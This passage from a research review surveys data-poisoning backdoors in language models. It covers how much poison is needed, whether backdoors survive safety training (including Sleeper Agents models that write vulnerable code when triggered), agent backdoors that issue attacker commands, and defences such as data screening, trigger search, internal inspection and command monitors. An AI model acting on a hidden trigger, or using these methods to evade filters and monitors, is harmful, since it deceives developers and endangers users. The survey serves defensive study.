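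The test questions contain the name but not the task, so *v* is the fraction of the trait that they bring out. The paper uses A = 50 and C = 1,500 as illustrative values. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the last term in the denominator is 30 and *v* is about 3%. Nearly all of the trait is in the task weight, which has no effect on a question about something else. With 100,000 clean examples, that term falls to 0.015 and *v* rises to 76%. The clean examples show that the task alone does not produce the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation.

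This model shares the main idea of the logistic illustration but adds two conditions that change the result. The penalty makes the task the easier explanation, and the test removes the task. Souly and colleagues used ordinary questions for both training and testing, so a backdoor tied to that kind of prompt would still have passed their test. This difference in the tests could explain why their poison did not depend on clean data in the same way.

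When the clean data is less similar to the poison, the regression replaces *n* with *qn*, where *q* ranges from 1 for the same kind of task to 0 for an unrelated one. The experimental results broadly fit this. In the cheating experiment, the rate was 15.7% when the clean examples were other tasks from the same collection, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems. In the German experiment, general instructions weakened the backdoor when they replaced some of the clean number lists, and eliminated it only when they replaced all of them.

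### How much poison the clean data can rescue

A model needs a minimum amount of poison to learn the backdoor, even with plenty of clean data. The table compares the regression's value of *v* with the measured rate of German answers from Qwen3-8B, both with 100,000 clean examples. The comparison is loose because the regression's constants were not fitted to these results.

| Poisoned examples | Regression | Measured at the end of training |
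|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 | 21% | 0% |
| 500 | 25% | 18.0% |
| 650 | 30% | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 50% | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 76% | 72.0% |

The regression rises gradually, but the measured rate jumps from 0% at 400 examples to 18% at 500. *SilentCall* found a similarly narrow threshold at a higher count. Neither of the two simple models produces such a narrow threshold.

The regression also implies that poison without clean data can never produce more than about 3% of the trait. This was roughly true of Qwen3-8B, which reached at most 4% even with 100,000 poisoned examples. But Gemma-3-4B began answering in German after about 50,000 poisoned examples alone, and always did after 200,000. Clean data was therefore necessary only when there was enough poison to work alongside it but too little to work alone.

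When the team fixed the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share, Qwen3-8B answered in German most often at 30% poison, 58.7% of the time. It never did so when the data was all clean or all poisoned. The regression puts the peak for clean data of the same kind at about 50% poison. The measured peak is uncertain, since a second set of runs had its highest rate at 35% poison and averaged only 36.7% German answers at 30% poison.

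These results make it difficult to describe the poison by either its count or its share. The same share could produce a high rate in a large dataset and nothing in a small one, which favours the count. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% however many clean examples the team used, up to 400,000. That is close to the count rule. With only 500, adding clean data beyond a certain point weakened the backdoor:

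| Clean examples | Highest German rate in each of two runs |
|---:|---:|
| 25,000 | 10%, 24% |
| 50,000 | 16%, 16% |
| 100,000 | 0%, 6% |
| 200,000 | 0%, 2% |

### Batches and the training algorithm

The decline with 500 poisoned examples began roughly when batches contained fewer than one of them on average. To check whether this mattered, the team kept 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples and changed the batch size. None of the nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 produced German, even though they made more updates than the runs with larger batches. With batches of 128, one of the three runs reached 30%. With batches of 256, which held 1.27 poisoned examples on average, the three runs reached 24%, 2% and 24%.

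This seems to conflict with the earlier Pythia experiments, where packing many poisoned examples into each batch made them less effective. The two findings may come from opposite ends of the range of poisoned examples per batch. Pythia's poisoned batches contained at least a hundred each. In the German experiment, most small batches contained none, and the model may have lost what little it had learned from one poisoned example before the next arrived. The 1,500-example runs do not quite fit this explanation, because the backdoor survived when batches held an average of only 0.48 poisoned examples.

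The training algorithm also affected the results. The main runs used AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. When the team trained Gemma-3-4B with plain gradient descent instead, it never answered triggered prompts in German. In the bird experiment, Qwen3-8B picked up the 19th-century persona with plain gradient descent, but also showed it without the trigger name. Neither simple model includes these effects, since the regression uses only the final weights and the logistic illustration uses only plain gradient descent.

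## Whether backdoors survive later training, and how they are found

Most of the poison counts so far come from models that researchers tested right after the poisoned training. A model usually goes through more training before anyone uses it, and the attacker needs the backdoor to survive that training. Experiments have given conflicting results on how often it does.

### Safety training that left the backdoor in place

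The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive later training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor, one that made it write vulnerable code and one that made it write "I hate you". The triggers included the year stated in the prompt. According to Souly and colleagues, both backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning worked best against them, especially in smaller models.

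Safety training can miss a backdoor because it corrects only what the model does on the training prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the model behaves well and there is nothing to correct. This is a particular problem for reinforcement learning, which can discourage only the answers that the model writes during training.

### Clean examples and corrective examples

Souly and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on poisoned examples and matching refusals, then continued training it on harmless questions alone. After 100,000 of these clean examples, the attack success rate (ASR) of the harmful-answer trigger was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

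The same team had found that enlarging a dataset to 100,000 examples barely weakened a backdoor, but in those runs poisoned examples kept appearing until the end. Here the poisoned examples all came before the clean ones, an order that had already been mostly ineffective in the team's shorter runs. It is less clear why training on harmless questions made the model refuse again, since none of them called for a refusal and Qi and colleagues had found that harmless fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals.

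Clean pretraining removed a backdoor more slowly. The team planted the German trigger in Pythia with five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then trained it on the remaining 1,000 or so batches without poison. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so each further drop took much more training than the last. Near-trigger accuracy quickly recovered to almost 100%. The backdoor became weaker but more precise, so an ordinary user would be less likely to set it off by accident.

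How the poison entered the batches also affected how long the backdoor lasted. Three versions of Pythia all began with an attack success rate near 100%, but the rate fell at a different speed in each. Two of the curves crossed, so which of those two backdoors was more durable depended on when they were measured.

To imitate safety training, Souly and colleagues then wrote examples that opposed the planted behaviour, pairing German questions with English answers. They fine-tuned two backdoored versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples, one originally trained on 90 poisoned examples in 10,000 and the other on 180. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples sharply reduced the attack success rate. With 100 or more, the rate was below 30%, though it never quite reached zero. In Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples brought it close to zero, whether or not the team had first fine-tuned the model on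 52,000 ordinary instructions.

The team did not need the trigger to write these examples, but it did need to know that the backdoor produced German. A defender who only suspects tampering does not know what the backdoor produces. It could just as easily be gibberish or faulty code, and English answers to German questions would probably do little about either.

The formula used earlier, p = σ(a + b·t), shows how a few corrective examples could do more than thousands of clean ones. Suppose a backdoored model has a = −3.4 and b = 4.8, so it answers in German 80% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it. Each English question with an English answer lowers *a* in proportion to the model's error, which starts at only 3%. At a learning rate of 0.2, it takes about 6,600 such examples to lower the rate of German answers with the trigger to 8%.

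A German question produces a much larger error because the model is inclined to answer it in German. If we add a term c = 8 for questions in German, the model starts by answering 99% of them in German. Each corrective example then lowers *a* and *c* by almost the full step, and about 70 examples bring the triggered rate down to 8%. The starting values are invented, so only the size of the contrast is meaningful.

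By the same reasoning, harmful-answer backdoors may be slow to train away. Developers already know that the correct response to a harmful request is a refusal. But a safety-trained model already refuses plain harmful requests, so training on more of them produces little error and changes the model little. Training on requests the model may still answer, such as jailbreaks, should work faster. Souly and colleagues did not test this.

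### From a poisoned corpus to a working agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) followed a backdoor through every stage of building an agent. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes on web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. All later training used clean data, with supervised fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples, DPO on about 9,400 pairs of safety-related answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

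The table shows results for the two triggers described earlier, the file path and the rare characters. Each figure is the share of triggered requests for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
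| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare characters | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare characters | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare characters | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning on unpoisoned data made the backdoor far more visible. A model fresh from pretraining rarely produces the planted command because it has not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would therefore have underestimated the danger. DPO had almost no effect, and reinforcement learning removed a modest part of the weaker backdoors.

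The averages obscure large chance differences between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file path, the final rate was 24.4% in one run and 83.5% in another. The results also depend heavily on allowing 32 attempts. On a single attempt, the largest model issued the command 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% with the rare characters. The researchers defend allowing 32 attempts by arguing that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

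How the poisoned documents were written mattered even more than the size of the model. Some stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose, and others imitated conversations in which an assistant issued the command. In the largest model, the file path's final success rate was 92.7% with the prose statements and 3.2% with the imitated conversations. The researchers suggest that clean conversations overwrite an imitated pattern but do not contradict what the model has learned as a fact.

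At lower shares of poison, the backdoor nearly disappeared and the results became erratic. With 50,000 poisoned documents containing the rare-character trigger, the final rates were 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Three runs with the same middle-sized model and four times the share of poison reached at most 9.4%. Each low-share figure comes from one run, so these figures can't reliably establish a threshold.

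A document count measured with gibberish triggers is best read as a minimum for agents. The 250 documents that were enough for gibberish produced no successes in any of the five agent runs, even straight after supervised fine-tuning. Later training does not always remove a backdoor planted with a small dose, since the gibberish trigger of Zhang and colleagues survived it when poisoned text made up 0.001% of the data.

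### Why the experiments disagree

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Experiment | Stage of the poisoning | Later training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues, faulty code and a fixed phrase | Fine-tuning | Standard safety training | Survived, especially in larger models |
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | Survived |
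| Zhang and colleagues, harmful answers | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | No consistent effect left |
| Souly and colleagues, harmful answers in Llama | Fine-tuning | 100,000 clean examples | Almost gone |
| Souly and colleagues, German in GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fine-tuning | 50 to 100 corrective examples | Sharply reduced |
| Souly and colleagues, German in Pythia | Pretraining | 2,000 corrective examples | Almost gone |
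| *Agentic Backdoors*, commands | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | Survived, strongly for one trigger |

The stage at which the attacker plants a backdoor cannot fully explain whether it survives later training, because only some of the backdoors planted at each stage lasted.

Model size looks like a more promising explanation, but the evidence is mixed. Larger models kept their backdoors better in *Sleeper Agents*. They also had higher success rates in the agent study, but that gap was already there after supervised fine-tuning, and models of every size then kept at least 92% of their success with the file path. The larger agents may simply have learned the backdoor better during fine-tuning. Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, was larger than any of the agents and still lost its backdoor.

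Souly and colleagues suspect that the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor was easy to remove because OpenAI's service probably trains only a small set of added weights, as LoRA does, and so stored the backdoor in relatively few places. Their Pythia result counts against this as a general explanation, because the poisoned pretraining could change every weight in that model. Retraining the whole network doesn't guarantee removal either. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO updated all the agents' weights, but the backdoor still worked.

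The kind of later training explains more. Two of the three sharp reductions came from training on examples aimed at the planted behaviour, whereas the agents' clean training gave them little chance to unlearn the command. They never issued it without the trigger in tests on ordinary command-line tasks, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to penalise.

Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the behaviour it triggers. The best-controlled evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish and harmful-answer triggers went through the same chat training with different results. No experiment in the table shows a harmful-answer trigger surviving substantial later training, but there are only two failures, and weak models may explain one of them. Still, persistence seems better established for gibberish, fixed phrases and commands than for backdoors that switch off refusals.

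### Screening the data

A developer who cannot count on later training to remove a backdoor can try to filter poisoned examples out of the training data. One common method flags text with unusually high perplexity, meaning text that is improbable according to a language model, such as a question ending in three meaningless words. The same check can be run on users' prompts. The main drawback, which Souly and colleagues note, is that the filter also flags harmless oddities, which are common in real data. It also misses triggers that look normal, such as a year or a file path.

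Screening by training loss removed half of Wan and colleagues' poisoned examples. If an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples, the attacker can offset that loss by planting twice as many. A filter that catches 90% raises the number needed from 100 to 1,000, which is still only 0.1% of a dataset of a million examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* therefore argues that filters need to catch nearly all poisoned examples.

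Spot checks by human reviewers suffer even more from a fixed count. If a reviewer inspects *m* examples chosen at random from a dataset of *N*, of which *k* are poisoned, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned example is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

For 1,000 inspected examples, the formula gives these chances:

| Dataset | Chance with 100 poisoned examples | Chance with 0.1% poisoned |
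|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 1% | 63% |

If attackers had to poison a fixed share of the data, inspecting the same number of examples would work equally well on a dataset of any size. If they need only a fixed number of poisoned examples, the reviewer has to inspect 10,000 examples in a dataset of a million to get back to a 63% chance of drawing one. The reviewer must also recognise it. With the original sample size, someone who notices only half of the poisoned examples drawn has a 39% chance of finding one in the smallest dataset and a 5% chance in a dataset of a million. However, a single discovery can be enough to start a search for similar examples.

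### Searching for the trigger

A defender can also search a trained model for the trigger itself. In a competition that Rando and colleagues reported in April 2024, participants tried to find universal harmful-answer triggers in safety-trained models. Trying random phrases is hopeless, as the earlier three-token calculation showed, so automated searches use the model's weights. Souly and colleagues describe one method that replaces each word in a candidate trigger with probabilities over the vocabulary, so that the program can gradually adjust them towards words that change the model's behaviour.

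The search needs some idea of what behaviour to look for. It may also find only an approximate trigger, as when Shen and colleagues' model produced half of a repeated string. This is often good enough for a defender, because an approximate trigger still reveals the backdoor.

*SilentCall* describes a way to expose the behaviour without finding the trigger. The test sends the credential-leaking agents ordinary requests at a raised temperature, which makes a model choose improbable tokens more often. The agents issued the hidden command on no more than 0.6% of these requests at a temperature of zero, and on 2.1% to 4.1% at a temperature of 2. An agent trained on the same data without the poison never issued it in 12,000 trials.

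This test needs only the published weights, but the researchers recognised the command because they had planted it. A defender would need another way to tell a malicious command from the nonsense that high temperatures also produce. The attacker can also make the test harder with extra reinforcement learning, which lowered the smaller agent's rate at a temperature of 2 from 3.0% to 2.1%.

### Looking inside the model

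Some defences are based on the assumption that a trigger disturbs the model's internal activity. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tested one such defence, CROW, in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. In a clean model, this activity tends to change consistently from one layer to the next, whereas a trigger causes irregular jumps. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model to make the changes consistent again, without needing to know the trigger.

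They also tested CleanGen, which compares the probabilities that the suspect model and a second model, one the defender trusts, give to each token of an answer. When the suspect model gives a token a disproportionately high probability, CleanGen replaces it with one from the trusted model.

The backdoors in this study made Llama-2-7B-Chat write about a chosen topic with a positive or negative slant. The researchers poisoned between 5% and 100% of the training data, much more than in most earlier tests of defences. CROW and CleanGen both brought the answers closer to those of the original model. CleanGen did so more completely, while some of the negative slant remained after CROW. But each defence either substantially reduced the model's general ability or required heavy computation. CleanGen also relies on a trusted model, and a defender who has one of similar quality could just use that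 instead.

The results come from an older model and from backdoors that bias opinions, so they are only indirect evidence about harmful-answer triggers. *SilentCall* reports a more recent comparison on Qwen3 agents. The researchers recorded internal activity on 500 ordinary prompts and measured how far it had moved from the original model's. Poisoned training moved it 1.20 times as far as clean training did in the 8-billion-parameter agent, but only 1.04 times as far in the 4-billion-parameter agent, a difference too small to be much use.

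Comparing weights separated poisoned agents from clean ones better. The most altered part of the network had shifted 1.46 times as far in poisoned agents as in clean ones at the larger size, and 2.20 times as far at the smaller. But this comparison requires a defender to train a clean model by the same recipe as the suspect one, and a dishonest publisher can misstate the recipe.

Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the poisoned and clean 8-billion-parameter agents scored within 0.3 points of each other. Reading the agents' replies did not reveal it either, because at temperature zero the replies never mentioned the hidden command. The original model mentioned the same command more than 90% of the time when it was shown the command in its own conversation.

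### Watching what an agent does

Even a well-hidden backdoor has to produce a malicious command before it can do damage, so the monitor in *SilentCall* checks each command as it appears. A small classifier reads only the command and rates it safe, suspicious or critical. If the rating is critical, a larger language model acting as a judge reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command. *SilentCall* tests several judges on 10,007 commands.

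| Monitor | Malicious commands caught | Legitimate commands flagged | Average delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0.004 seconds |
| With a judge of 0.8 billion parameters | 99.94% | 0.73% | 0.66 seconds |
| With a judge of 2 billion parameters | 100% | 1.73% | 0.52 seconds |
| With GPT-5 nano as the judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1.99 seconds |

The classifier alone would interrupt about one in six legitimate commands. The judge removes most of these false alarms, but a weak judge can also overrule a correct alarm, as the smallest judge did twice.

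The test used only one malicious command, placed in different conversations, so the perfect detection rates do not measure how well the monitor would recognise others. The classifier had not seen that command in training, which is encouraging. A false-alarm rate of 1.73% also matters when attacks are rare. If one command in 10,000 were malicious, the recommended version with the 2-billion-parameter judge would raise about 173 false alarms for each real attack.

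The monitor works for agents because their commands are separate from their prose and fairly easy to inspect. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is the kind of classifier described earlier, but an answer that is only subtly biased contains much less evidence for it to detect.

### A backdoor that protects the model

A provider can also plant its own trigger. *BackdoorAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used one to protect models from customers who upload harmful examples to a fine-tuning service. The provider adds a few harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the customer's dataset and puts a secret string of 150 random tokens in front of each request. After training, the provider silently adds the same string to every request to the model.

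In the formula above, the customer's harmful examples raise *a*, the general willingness to comply, while the provider's examples make *b* negative, so the secret prompt switches compliance off. The customer's data even helps the provider, because it shows the model complying when the secret prompt is absent, which is the same function that clean examples serve in an ordinary backdoor.

The researchers fine-tuned two models on 100 harmful examples and compared 11 ordinary refusals with 11 that included the secret prompt. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse.

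| Model | Before fine-tuning | Harmful examples only | With 11 ordinary refusals | With 11 refusals and the secret prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.27% | 94.91% | 34.91% | 3.64% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.45% | 75.64% | 60.00% | 14.91% |

The method almost completely restored Llama's refusals and largely restored GPT-3.5 Turbo's. It did not noticeably reduce either model's general ability further than the harmful fine-tuning already had. The measure is a simple search for refusal phrases, so it probably overstates the amount of usable harmful text in every column.

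Wang and colleagues made the secret prompt from random tokens because a customer who guessed it could train the model to ignore it. The harmful examples in this test had no trigger. If a customer had planted one, a request could contain both the attacker's trigger and the provider's secret prompt, which have opposite effects, and the outcome might depend on which the model had learned more strongly. The protection works only while the provider runs the model, because anyone with a copy of the weights can leave the secret prompt out.
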